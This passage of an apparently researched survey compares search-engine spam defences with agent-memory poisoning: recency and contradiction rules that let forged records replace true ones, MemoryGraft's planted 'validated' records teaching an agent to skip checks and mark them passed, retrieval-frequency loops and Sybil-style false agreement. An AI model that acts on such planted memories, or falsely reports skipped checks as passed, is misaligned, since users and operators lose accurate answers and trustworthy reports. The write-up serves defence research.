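The planted record wins although the true one is more relevant and more important. The true record would score only 2.03 even if its relevance and importance were both at the maximum of 1. If no search retrieves either record, the planted one stays ahead for about eight and a half days. If the agent had used the true record a day earlier, its recency would be 0.89 and its score 2.44, which is enough to win. The attack therefore works best on facts that the agent rarely needs.

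A recency weight below about 0.36 would put the true record first. But it would also keep the old account first if the landlord really had changed banks, because the calculation is the same.

A better rule might depend on the kind of fact. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) criticises memories that handle time the same way for every relation, and presents a module that learns to distinguish static relations, such as a person's birthplace, from dynamic ones, such as an employer. This resembles Yahoo's sorting of queries. Such a rule would give a "new" birthplace no advantage. However, bank accounts and addresses change, so the rule would still favour newer claims about many of the facts a thief would want to alter.

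### Language models favour recent dates

Many current memory systems have no recency term in their scoring, but some of them use a language model to choose or reorder the results, which can bring back the preference for newer records. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as rerankers, which reorder the results of a first search to improve the ranking.

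Fang and colleagues first had a model rerank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two public test collections. They then added an artificial publication date to the start of each passage, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The last-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top passage got 1926. The model then reranked the dated passages.

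A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. It added a 1980 date to the passage the model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Because of cost, the test covered only the four open models.

| Model | Top ten newer by, 2021 collection (years) | Top ten newer by, 2022 collection (years) | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | not tested |
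| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | not tested |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 8.9% |

Larger models were generally less affected, but none was immune. One passage moved 95 places.

Neighbouring passages were dated a year apart, so a shift of 4.78 years means that the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked an average of 4.78 places lower than the original top ten. Sorting the list purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The test may overstate the preference for newer passages. The original top ten had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages, even at random, would have made the top ten newer.

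The pairs are stronger evidence and closer to agent memory, where a true record and a planted one may match a question equally well. But the dates in the pairs were 45 years apart, while records in an agent's memory may differ by days or months. Fang and colleagues did not test the effect of the gap's size. All seven models are also older than those current agents use.

The dates in these tests were ordinary text at the start of each passage, so an attacker who writes a record can add one without access to the system's timestamps. An operator could remove dates from the text before a model judges relevance, then use the system's own timestamps in a separate step. This would fail for records whose meaning depends on a date, such as a train booking.

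### When the newest claim replaces the old one

When a memory system uses recency only to score records, the true record can still outrank a planted one. Many systems also retire a record when a newer one contradicts it, so a planted record that appears newer can remove the true one from the ranking.

Preferring newer records can make an agent's answers more accurate. *TEPA* (2026) tests this on updated facts from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agent memory. Keeping only the latest value gave the right answer 89.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a memory that kept every value. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites much lower scores for two widely used systems on the benchmark's single-fact questions, 18.0 for Mem0 and 7.0 for Zep.

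The benchmark assumes that the newest statement is right, even if it is false in the real world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, applied this rule mechanically and answered 80.25% of the questions about conflicting facts. One list of facts gives the capital of India first as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, a town in Italy, but the official answer is New Delhi, so following the benchmark's own rule gives a wrong answer.

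They found 67 questions whose official answers depend on overwritten statements in this way. Two models that could read the whole list got 10.4% and 11.9% of these right, compared with 84.7% and 82.6% of the questions that the rule solves. This suggests that the models also answered from the newest statement. Most of the benchmark rewards accepting a false update, so a high score is not evidence that a memory would resist a planted one.

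Systems apply the rule in different ways. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) presents MemStrata, which splits a simple fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "sister", "lives in" and "Lyon". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid. It does this without a similarity score or a language model, so a plain false sentence is enough to replace a true fact.

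*FadeMem* (2026) weakens the old record instead of closing it. When a language model decides that a new record contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old record's strength by

$$\exp\left(-\rho \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_{\text{old}}}{W},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right)$$

Here τ is the time of each record, *W* is a window in days, and ρ sets how strong the effect is. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. If ρ is 1 and *W* is 30 days, a record three days older than the new one keeps 90% of its strength, while one 30 or more days older keeps only 37%. A single new claim therefore weakens long-standing facts the most.

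Other designs require more than a later date. In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark for speech agents, a new value replaces an old one only if it concerns the same entity, comes later, counts as an update and passes a threshold for writing. This stops a passing mention from overwriting a fact, but an attacker can word a false claim as an update, as KEPo does. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares the strength of the evidence first and uses recency only to break ties. That should protect a well-supported fact unless an attacker can also fake the evidence.

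*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) argues against using one rule for every conflict. The sister's move to Marseille replaces a fact that used to be true. If the user says that his sister never lived in Lyon, the old record was never true. If the user likes window seats on trains but aisle seats on planes, both records are true, and a rule that always keeps the newest record would delete a correct preference even without an attacker.

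### Zep's two clocks

When a new fact replaces an old one, the memory service Zep keeps the old fact and records when it was replaced. Each fact has four timestamps (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). Two give the period when the fact was true in the world, and the other two give the times when the system added it and marked it as no longer valid.

When a new fact arrives in Zep, a language model compares it with related facts. If it contradicts one of them for an overlapping period, Zep marks the old fact as ending when the new one became valid. Rasmussen and colleagues write that Zep "consistently prioritizes new information", with newness judged by order of arrival.

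Suppose the memory correctly records that the sister has lived in Marseille since 1 March. On 10 June the agent reads a forged email claiming that she moved to Nice on 1 June.

| Fact | True from | True until | Added by Zep | Marked invalid by Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Marseille | 1 March | 1 June | 10 March | 10 June |
| Lives in Nice (false) | 1 June | – | 10 June | – |

The forger chose the 1 June date, which appears twice in the table, but not the 10 June date. Zep's documentation page *Facts* explains that the service infers a fact's period of validity from the text and its reference time, and warns that these dates do not establish that the fact is true. The forger could also have written in the email that the sister moved on 1 April. Zep would then presumably end the Marseille record on that date, and the agent would give a wrong answer about where she lived in May.

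ElephantBroker avoids this by ending the old fact's validity when the new fact enters the store. *LEDGER* never reads dates from the text and treats a value as valid from the moment someone states it. As a result, neither can give the right date for a genuine move that the agent learns about weeks later.

Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* describes an attack in which a claim with a fake later event time replaces a verified fact. The company argues that storing event time and acceptance time separately prevents this attack. But the article also says that a false newer claim still displaces the true fact in current results until someone repairs the memory. Both statements can be correct because storing the two times separately prevents a forger from hiding when a claim arrived, but Zep gives priority to the latest arrival, so the forger doesn't need a fake date.

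The second clock mainly helps with repair. If an operator learns that an email account was compromised on 10 June, they can list every fact that Zep added after that date with one search, and every fact that it marked invalid with another. Deleting the forged email doesn't restore the Marseille fact, which stays invalid until someone edits its timestamps. *LEDGER* reports that an update in Mem0, by contrast, overwrites the stored text, so the old value is lost.

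Keeping old facts can also make answers worse. In *Ground Truth First*, a memory that stored each version as a separate dated fact answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, while one that described the history in prose answered 79. The first scored lower because searches returned outdated values along with current ones. An operator could keep the outdated facts for repairs and leave them out of ordinary searches.

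### What a reliable clock can do

Memory operators are in a better position than search engines to record when text first appeared. A crawler visits a page some time after it is published, but everything an agent stores passes through the operator's software, which can date it on arrival. Zep warns of an exception when a model can write to the memory service directly, because an attacker may be able to get the model to set the arrival date.

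Summaries can also make old claims look new. A summary the agent writes in June may repeat a planted claim from an email it read in March. If the memory software treats the summary as a June record, it freshens the old claim just as a publisher freshens an old article. The reflections in *Generative Agents* have the same problem, since they enter the store as new records. The software could instead give each summary the arrival date of its source text, as long as it tracks that source.

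Search engines' measures of how much a page has really changed are less useful in memory because records are so short. One changed word in a long article rarely justifies a new date. But if "Marseille" becomes "Nice" in a six-word record, the fact changes even though five of the six words stay the same. MemStrata's comparison of objects works better. It treats a repeated value as a duplicate and a different value as a change, so an attacker doesn't create a new fact by resending the same claim. This works only when the software can extract a simple fact from the text.

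An attacker may also be able to exploit timing when every timestamp is correct. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the way memories form, includes tests that vary only the times at which events finish. In a memory with limited space, changing the timing alone reproduced the benchmark's poisoned selection of records in all 144 cases. In a memory that processed events in order of arrival, it reproduced the poisoned state in all 209 cases, and the attack succeeded in 56.8% of them. Accurate dates would help an investigator reconstruct what happened but wouldn't have prevented it.

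Dates also don't show which of two claims is true. A genuine email about the sister's move and a forged one could arrive in the same minute and give the same moving date, so the memory would store identical timestamps for both. An operator could make new claims wait until the user confirms them. Google's patent application describes a similar limit on how fast a page's rank can grow, with exceptions for authoritative sites such as government pages. But a delay does the most harm when the agent needs new information quickly. If an airline cancels tomorrow's flight, the agent has to act on the message today, so the operator needs a way to verify that the airline sent it.

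## Importance and popularity: self-assigned weight, clicks and repeated retrieval

An allergy matters as much five years after the user mentions it as it did that day, but a ranking based on freshness would eventually rank it too low. Search engines and memory systems therefore also estimate an item's lasting value, which they can base on the author's claims, software's judgment of the text, or how often people or programs use the item.

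### What authors claim about their own text

The keywords meta tag is a list of terms in a web page's code that describes the page to search engines. Visitors normally don't see it. Google (2009) explained that it had ignored the tag for years because site owners had so often filled it with irrelevant words. For example, a company that adds a competitor's name to its own tag has no effect on Google's ranking. According to a later note on the 2009 post, Google still doesn't support the tag.

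The tag was easy to abuse because adding a false entry took little effort and no reader would notice it. The same is true when the writer of a memory record labels it important or verified.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used such labels against an agent that learns from its past tasks. The agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter running on GPT-4o, analyses data by writing and running code. It stores the steps of tasks it judges successful, and later retrieves similar records and imitates them. Because the store is meant to hold only successes, any record in it looks like a good example.

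The attacker supplies a document containing code, such as a README file in a code repository. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store of 110 records. One hundred describe sound practice, and ten describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and recording it as passed. The planted records are worded like ordinary data requests and carry the labels "validated" and "safe".

For each request, the system takes the top three records by BM25 and the top three by embedding, and merges them. Across 12 test requests, the searches returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. Picking 48 records at random would have returned about four planted ones.

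The result is weak evidence of the labels' effect, because Srivastava and He didn't test the same records without them. The planted records covered topics in the test requests, such as schema checks and anonymisation, and competed against 100 sound records that the attacker also wrote. Srivastava and He describe the agent adopting the shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, and such code could do much worse than plant records.

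### When a model rates importance

A system can ignore the author's labels and judge the text itself. The spam classifiers described earlier did this for web pages using word statistics. In *Generative Agents*, a language model reads each record and rates its importance, so an attacker can try to word a record to get a higher rating. The system never revises the rating, so a record that gets an inflated rating keeps it.

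Suppose the importance ratings in a store run from 2 to 9, and clever wording raises a planted record's rating from 4 to 9. Its scaled importance rises from 0.29 to 1. With equal weights, this raises the record's score as much as an increase in relevance of 71% of its full range. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the rule for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. With those weights, the same change in importance is equivalent to 48% of the relevance range.

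There is little direct evidence that wording affects these ratings. The closest is *MemMorph* (2026), an attack meant to steer an agent towards a risky tool. It places a cue before the harmful content so that the model writing the memory treats what follows as worth keeping. The cue targets what the model stores rather than the rating it assigns, but both depend on the model's judgment of what matters.

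There is better evidence that models overrate their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions, grade their answers without seeing the correct ones, and store the answers with their grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. No attacker was involved. If a planted record leads an agent to a wrong answer, the agent may therefore also give that answer a good grade and store it as a new record.

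### Clicks and click spam

Spammers can fake clicks, though clicks seem harder to fake than a tag because they come from visitors. Spirin and Han describe spammers who submit a query, click on their own page in the results, and run scripts on many machines to hide the pattern. They also click on competitors' advertisements to use up the competitors' budgets and take over the advertising space.

Honest clicks can mislead too. People rarely look beyond the first few results, so a page at the top gets clicks partly because of its position. An engine that rewarded every click equally would help keep it there.

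The usual correction is inverse propensity scoring, which divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If everyone looks at the first result and 20% look at the fifth, a click on the fifth counts five times as much, so 15 clicks there outweigh 50 on the first. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that this method usually assumes every clicked page is relevant. People also click on poor results because they trust the engine's ranking.

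Agichtein, Brill and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared clicks with the behaviour they expected for each query and used the difference to predict which results people preferred. They list click-spam detection as another use for such models.

### How an early lead feeds itself

Memory systems usually have no clicks to count, so some treat retrieval as a sign of value. In *Generative Agents*, for example, retrieving a memory resets its recency. *CAMeR* (2026) gives every record a weight that falls by 1% per round and rises with use. After 20 rounds, the records in use had weights of 0.92 to 1, while unused ones had fallen to 0.818.

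On 4 May 2026, Mem0 added a feature of this kind, which is off by default. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, it multiplies each record's search score by a factor based on when and how often searches have returned that record. The factor is about 1.5 for a new or just-retrieved record, 0.4 to 0.6 after weeks without retrieval, and never less than 0.3.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lyon, and the memory holds a genuine record with a relevance score of 0.50 and a planted one with 0.40. The table shows their final scores.

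| Situation | Honest record | Planted record |
|---|---|---|
| Decay off | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Honest record idle for weeks (0.5), planted record new (1.5) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Months later, if searches return only the planted record | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| If searches return both records | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If the search returns only one result, that result is the new planted record, and each later search boosts it again while the honest record keeps losing weight. The planted record's score rises from 2.4 to four times the honest record's. If the search returns both records, both get the boost, and the more relevant one ranks first again. The loop therefore depends on records falling outside the top *k*.

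The limits of 0.3 and 1.5 cap the gap at fivefold, so a frequently used record can tie with an idle one that is five times as relevant. Mem0's documentation nevertheless says this effect never dominates relevance.

Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* describes a test with eight records. With decay off, a search about penicillin ranked the user's allergy first, with a score of 0.3179. With decay on, after 12 rounds of searches had built up the access history of a trivia article about the discovery of penicillin, the article ranked first with 0.3920 and the allergy dropped out of the top five. Dividing the article's score by 1.5 gives about 0.26, so the article was probably less relevant than the allergy. Decay did help with the three questions about changing facts. The current record ranked first for all three with decay on, but for only one with it off. Mem0 advises leaving decay off when a memory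 consists mainly of lasting facts such as allergies and legal commitments.

An attacker might exploit this by sending emails that make the agent search for the same topic repeatedly, which would be the memory version of click spam. Mem0 keeps only the last 20 accesses for each record, so further searches can refresh the history but not lengthen it. Years of regular use of a legitimate record can also count for no more than 20 retrievals. OpenMemory's *Decay Algorithm* has no such cap. Its access multiplier, which slows a record's decay, is 1 + 0.3 log(1 + *n*) after *n* accesses. That gives 1.54 after five accesses, 2.18 after 50 and about 3.07 after 1,000, so each extra access still helps, but by less than the one before.

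Frequent retrieval is also a doubtful sign of value. Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, found that a few items accounted for much of the use even when an agent moved through its environment at random. Use was more concentrated when a language model chose the moves.

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, did the opposite of Mem0 and lowered the scores of records that searches had already returned:

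$$\text{score} = \text{relevance} \times \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the system has marked the record down, κ sets how quickly the penalty grows, and λ is its upper limit. In the simplest version, every retrieval adds one to *n*. This improved all five tested memory systems' answers to questions about long conversations, but worsened three systems' answers to questions about group chats. When a trained model chose which records to mark down, results improved for all 15 combinations of system and benchmark, by 0.70 to 3.37 percentage points.

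Ranking popular records lower would weaken a planted record that keeps appearing in unrelated searches. But an attacker could exploit the simplest version of this penalty to push down a legitimate record by triggering searches that retrieve it repeatedly.

### When the agent writes the copies

A planted text can also gain weight through copies. If an agent follows a planted instruction to send an email, the new memory record of that session may contain the instruction's content. Yang and colleagues measured this in MemoryDojo by comparing each memory before and after the session in which the agent first read the attacker's text. They call it persistence when a later search returns a record from that first session, and propagation when the returned record picked up the text afterwards.

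The table shows the percentage breakdown of later tasks in which a search returned planted text. Each arrow goes from the result for the plain text to the result for the optimised text.

| System | Original records only | Later copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3 → 37.2 | 8.0 → 13.3 | 31.7 → 49.6 |
| Graphiti | 81.9 → 62.7 | 5.5 → 17.5 | 12.7 → 19.8 |
| Letta | 77.3 → 46.5 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 21.0 → 52.9 |
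| Mem0 | 78.1 → 53.9 | 0.9 → 4.3 | 21.0 → 41.7 |
| Memora | 62.4 → 47.7 | 6.6 → 12.5 | 31.1 → 39.8 |

With the optimised text, 63% of these A-MEM searches returned at least one copy. An operator who deleted only the original record would have left the planted content in those results. The copies would also have later dates and come from the agent's own sessions, which could make them look more trustworthy.

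MemoryDojo probably understates how much copying can occur, because it leaves retrieved records out of the transcript it saves. Copies arise only when the agent repeats the content, acts on it, or encounters it again in a tool result. A system that saved the model's whole input would copy the retrieved text again after every session.

The extra copies may help explain why agents acted on the optimised text more often. But those actions could also have produced the extra copies, since each action an agent takes can add a new record to its memory.

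In the mixed-domain trajectories, the agent acted on the text less often in later tasks in every system except Letta, where the rate stayed at around 15%, so copying didn't make the attack steadily stronger. Letta probably differed because the model always receives its core memory. Planting the text halfway through a trajectory generally reduced its effect. This may be because an early start helps, but text planted later also had to compete with more records.

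Asadolahi and colleagues model a similar loop for an agent's own mistakes. Let *p* be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is *e* = *e*₀ + κ*p*, where *e*₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ here measures how strongly bad records affect it. If the grader accepts wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability *s*, the memory settles where

$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

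They measured κ at about 0.38 for an agent that turns questions into database queries. With illustrative values of *e*₀ = 0.2, ℓ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, feedback raises the share of trusted records that are wrong from 12.2% to 16.5%, where it settles. A much higher κ could drive the share towards 100%.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after its environment confirms that the task succeeded, and ignore unsigned records. This should block records written by code in a README file. It wouldn't block a record that the agent itself wrote and signed after imitating a bad example, if the task appeared to succeed.

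### Search remedies when the agent is the only user

A search engine can discount suspicious clicks because it can compare them with clicks from many other users. In a personal memory, one agent makes all the searches, and an unusual pattern may only mean, for example, that the user is planning a trip. An operator could instead reinforce records when a user's request prompted the search but not when an incoming email did. *Measure Before You Manage* makes a related distinction by restarting a record's recency clock when retrieval selects the record but not when the software includes it automatically.

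Correcting for position works less well. A person may look at the fifth result 20% of the time, but a model receives every record in the top *k* and none of the others. Inverse propensity scoring divides by the chance that a record is seen, which is zero for an excluded record. No reweighting of past searches can therefore show whether a record that was never returned would have helped.

The system therefore has to try such records occasionally, and it needs to know whether they helped. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, scores each record by its results:

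$$\text{Memory Worth} = \frac{\text{successes when retrieved}}{\text{successes when retrieved} + \text{failures when retrieved}}$$

Simsek proves that this score approaches the true success rate if every record keeps some minimum chance of retrieval and conditions stay stable. In a simulation with 100 records, the scores also influenced retrieval, so records that scored well early could have kept dominating the results. The rank correlation between the scores and the records' true value still reached about 0.90, even without random exploration. When popular records failed, their scores fell, which stopped early popularity from reinforcing itself. Counting retrievals alone can't make this correction, because each retrieval raises a bad record's count whatever the outcome.

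The score failed in other simulations. When useful records appeared only in hard tasks, the score counted the tasks' difficulty against them, and the correlation fell to −0.33. Scoring only the hard tasks raised it to 0.14. This problem is much like position bias, since the score partly measures the circumstances in which the system used the record.

Simsek also paired a useful record with a nearly useless "hitchhiker". When searches always returned the two together, both ended with scores of about 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when about 30% of episodes used the good record alone. A planted record could earn credit in the same way, by appearing beside records that help the agent finish tasks. Random exploration would eventually separate the scores, but it could harm a real user by leaving out an allergy record, for example. An operator could instead rerun old requests offline,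 with and without a given record.

All of this depends on measuring success accurately. The planted records in MemoryGraft teach the agent to mark skipped checks as passed, so an agent that judged its own work would reward those records. Without an attacker, self-feedback can still help a little. *MEMOIR* (2026) combines a small exploration bonus with feedback on which records were useful. On 1,905 questions about long conversations, the agent's raw feedback raised the share of relevant records in the top five by 1.13 percentage points, and verified feedback raised it by 1.50. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the extra gain from verification is uncertain.

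Adding more judges may not help either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When Asadolahi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regrade Claude's stored answers, the correlation between the grades and the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32. A vote among three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes did no better. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81. But private facts, such as where the user's sister lives, may have no outside evidence to look up, in which case the agent has to ask the user.

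## Agreement: one author posing as many sources

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. Sources are independent if, given the truth, one source's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Agreement among records that one person wrote therefore adds little evidence, as does a vote among similar models.

Suppose a source has an 80% chance of reporting that a hotel in Lyon has closed if it has, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. One report multiplies the odds that the hotel has closed by 4, and three independent reports multiply them by 4³ = 64. If the probability of closure was 10% beforehand, one report raises it to 31% and three raise it to 88%. If the same person wrote all three, the second and third add no evidence, so the probability stays at 31%.

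A reader often can't tell which case applies. If there is a chance *q* that one author wrote all *n* reports, they multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.8\,q + 0.8^n(1-q)}{0.2\,q + 0.2^n(1-q)}$$

With *q* = 0.1, three reports multiply the odds by about 20 instead of 64. The multiplier peaks at about 21 with four reports and falls to about 9 with ten, because ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree.

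Sybil identities are apparent sources that one party controls. They add reports but no evidence. The same thing can happen without an attacker. Zep points out that ten messages from one account are still one source, that a model's restatement of a claim is not a new source, and that a trusted tool has not verified a web page just by repeating it.

### Why equal treatment fails

Researchers studied this problem in reputation systems, which score participants in a market or file-sharing network by who trusts whom. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) gives the central result. It treats participants as nodes in a graph, where a link from one to another expresses trust. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on the participants' names. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric. A rule is rank-sybilproof if no participant can, by creating Sybils,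 bring one of its identities level with, or above, someone who previously ranked higher.

By the theorem, no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof except trivial ones, such as giving everyone the same score. The theorem assumes that new identities are free and that the rule uses only the graph. The attacker can choose every link from its own identities but can't make honest participants link to them.

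To prove this, suppose the attacker ranks below an honest participant, Wendy. The attacker creates a copy of every other participant, then links the copies to one another and to itself exactly as the originals are linked. The graph now has two identical halves that meet at the attacker. Swapping the halves leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give Wendy and her copy the same score. The attacker controls the copy, so it now has an identity that scores as high as Wendy.

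An attacker would need to see the whole graph to copy it, but a much smaller attack can work. According to Loiseau's *Network Economics* lecture notes (2016), the theorem holds even if the attacker may add only one identity. For example, in the three-page web from the first section, page C had a PageRank of only 0.05, while A and B each had almost 0.5. If C's owner removes C's link to A, creates one more page, and links C and the new page to each other, all four pages score 0.25. If the owner instead creates two pages that exchange links with C, C scores 0.29, while A and B score 0.20 each.

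### Measuring trust from a fixed starting point

The proof breaks down if the rule scores everyone from the point of view of one chosen participant, because the two halves of the graph are then no longer interchangeable. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls such full personalisation necessary for a sybilproof system. But it isn't sufficient, and different rules give different guarantees.

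One such rule, max-flow, treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity. A participant's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the starting point. All flow to a Sybil must pass through the links that honest participants gave the attacker, so no Sybil can score higher than the attacker could alone.

The attacker can still lower other people's scores. Suppose the starting participant has one link to Wendy and one to the attacker, the attacker has a link to Wendy, and each link has a capacity of 1. Wendy then scores 2 and the attacker scores 1. If the attacker splits into two unconnected identities, one that keeps the incoming link and one that keeps the outgoing link, Wendy's score falls to 1, the same as the attacker's. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe max-flow as rank-sybilproof, but this example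 supports Loiseau's claim that it is not.

PathRank, which ranks participants by the length of the shortest path from the starting point, is rank-sybilproof. A Sybil that can be reached only through the attacker must be farther away than the attacker. The attacker also gains nothing by cutting links, since anyone whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks lower. But PathRank resists false agreement by ignoring how many people trust a participant, so it gives no weight to genuine agreement either. Someone with ten endorsements from people one step from the starting point ranks no higher than someone with one such endorsement.

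Stannat and colleagues raise another problem, which matters more for top-k retrieval. Under max-flow, a hundred Sybils behind one link of capacity 1 can each score 1, for a total of 100. None outscores the attacker, but together they could fill every place in a list of results. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the Sybils' total score with the score they would get as a single participant. A rule could prevent this gain by making the Sybils share the link's capacity, so that their total score is no more than 1.

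All these rules need a trustworthy starting point, and in a personal memory the user is an obvious choice. The next section covers how search engines have spread trust from chosen seed pages.

### Duplicates, crowding and limits per source

Search engines also use simpler measures against repeated content, the first of which is near-duplicate detection. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, then divides the number of shingles two texts share by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined. If the ratio is close to 1, the pages are probably copies, and the engine can show just one of them.

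The method works poorly on records as short as these:

- The user's sister has moved from Lyon to Nice
- The user's sister has moved from Lyon to Marseille
- Nice is where the user's sister lives these days

With three-word shingles, the first two records share 6 of 8 shingles and score 0.75, although they contradict each other. The first and third make the same claim but share only 1 of 13, for a score of 0.08. An attacker who rewords each copy therefore avoids the filter, while the filter may discard a correction as a duplicate. Embeddings are better at matching reworded text, but they also place contradictory statements close together.

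Software that can extract each record's claim could group records by claim and return one per group. This would stop a repeated claim from crowding out others, but it wouldn't show how many independent people made the claim.

The second measure limits the number of results from one site; Google's usual limit is two. The third reduces the weight of links between related hosts. Hilltop, a ranking algorithm that Krishna Bharat and George Mihaila published in 2001, treated two hosts as affiliated if their network addresses began with the same three numbers or their names shared a distinctive part. A page needed links from at least two expert pages on unaffiliated hosts to rank at all. A spammer could get around such a test by buying unrelated domain names and hosting them in different places, which costs more than adding pages to one site.

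A similar limit can work in memory. Suppose the AI agents of several employees share a memory, and one agent searches for the bank account that a Lyon hotel uses for deposits. Five colleagues have each contributed a correct record, and these score 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78. The search returns five records.

| Planted records | Limit | Planted in top five | Genuine in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
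| Three, scoring 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85 | None | 3 | 2 |
| Five, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 | None | 5 | 0 |
| Five, from one verified source | One record per source | 1 | 4 |
| Five, from three verified sources | One record per source | 3 | 2 |

When the model receives five records, three planted ones form a majority, and five leave no room for the correct account. Filling all five places is realistic, since PoisonedRAG's planted texts took most or all of them. A limit of one place per identity restricts the attacker to one place only if the attacker has one identity, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another verified identity. A digital signature on each record can prove which key signed it, but not that five keys belong to five people.

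The software must also apply the limit before it cuts the list to the top results. Suppose a search first collects the 20 highest-scoring records and then keeps one per source. An attacker who planted 20 high-scoring records from one source would fill the whole list, and the agent would receive one of them and nothing else. Zep makes the same point about filters and recommends restricting the sources before the search ranks anything. It also recommends limiting how much each source can write in a given time.

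A limit of one record per source would damage a personal memory, where most useful records come from the user. When the user asks for a train to Lyon, the agent may need both the user's preference for window seats and their sister's address. The software could instead let a source supply several facts but count it only once as support for any one claim.

### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent group

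Some defences look for agreement among the results after the search. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, developed one for language models that answer questions from web search results. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question separately from each document. The system discards documents from which the model can't answer.
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. Ten documents require 45 comparisons.
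3. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers again, using only the documents in that group.

The simpler of two guarantees assumes that the second model never makes a mistake and that fewer than half of the documents are corrupted. Honest documents then never contradict one another, so they form a consistent group containing more than half of the documents. A corrupted document contradicts all of them, so it can only belong to a smaller group of other corrupted documents. The system therefore keeps exactly the honest documents.

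The other guarantee allows mistakes but only up to one-fifth corrupted documents. Let *m* be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the second model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a corrupted one. The theorem requires

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

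for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, where *e* is about 2.718. If the errors are also independent of one another, the chance that a corrupted document gets into the largest group shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The first condition is demanding. With ten documents, two of them corrupted, ε₁ must be below 6.25% even for the most favourable μ. With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, it must be below 3.1%. The theorem thus requires many documents, but the more there are, the lower the rate of false contradictions must be. The second model that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. These figures include errors unrelated to contradictions, so they don't translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, but they don't show that the conditions hold.

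Simulations with few documents were more encouraging. With ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, corrupted documents almost never entered the largest group until more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were corrupted.

Shen and colleagues also tested the system on two question sets, replacing one of ten search results with a prompt injection. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that votes on keywords.

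| Questions | Method | No attack | Attack in last place | Attack in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No defence | 77 | 64 | 49 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71 | 70 | 68 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 76 | 70 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 66.6 | 41.0 | 31.2 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

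ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack and prevents most of the damage from a single corrupted document. In another test, with a smaller model and four of the ten documents corrupted, it answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG.

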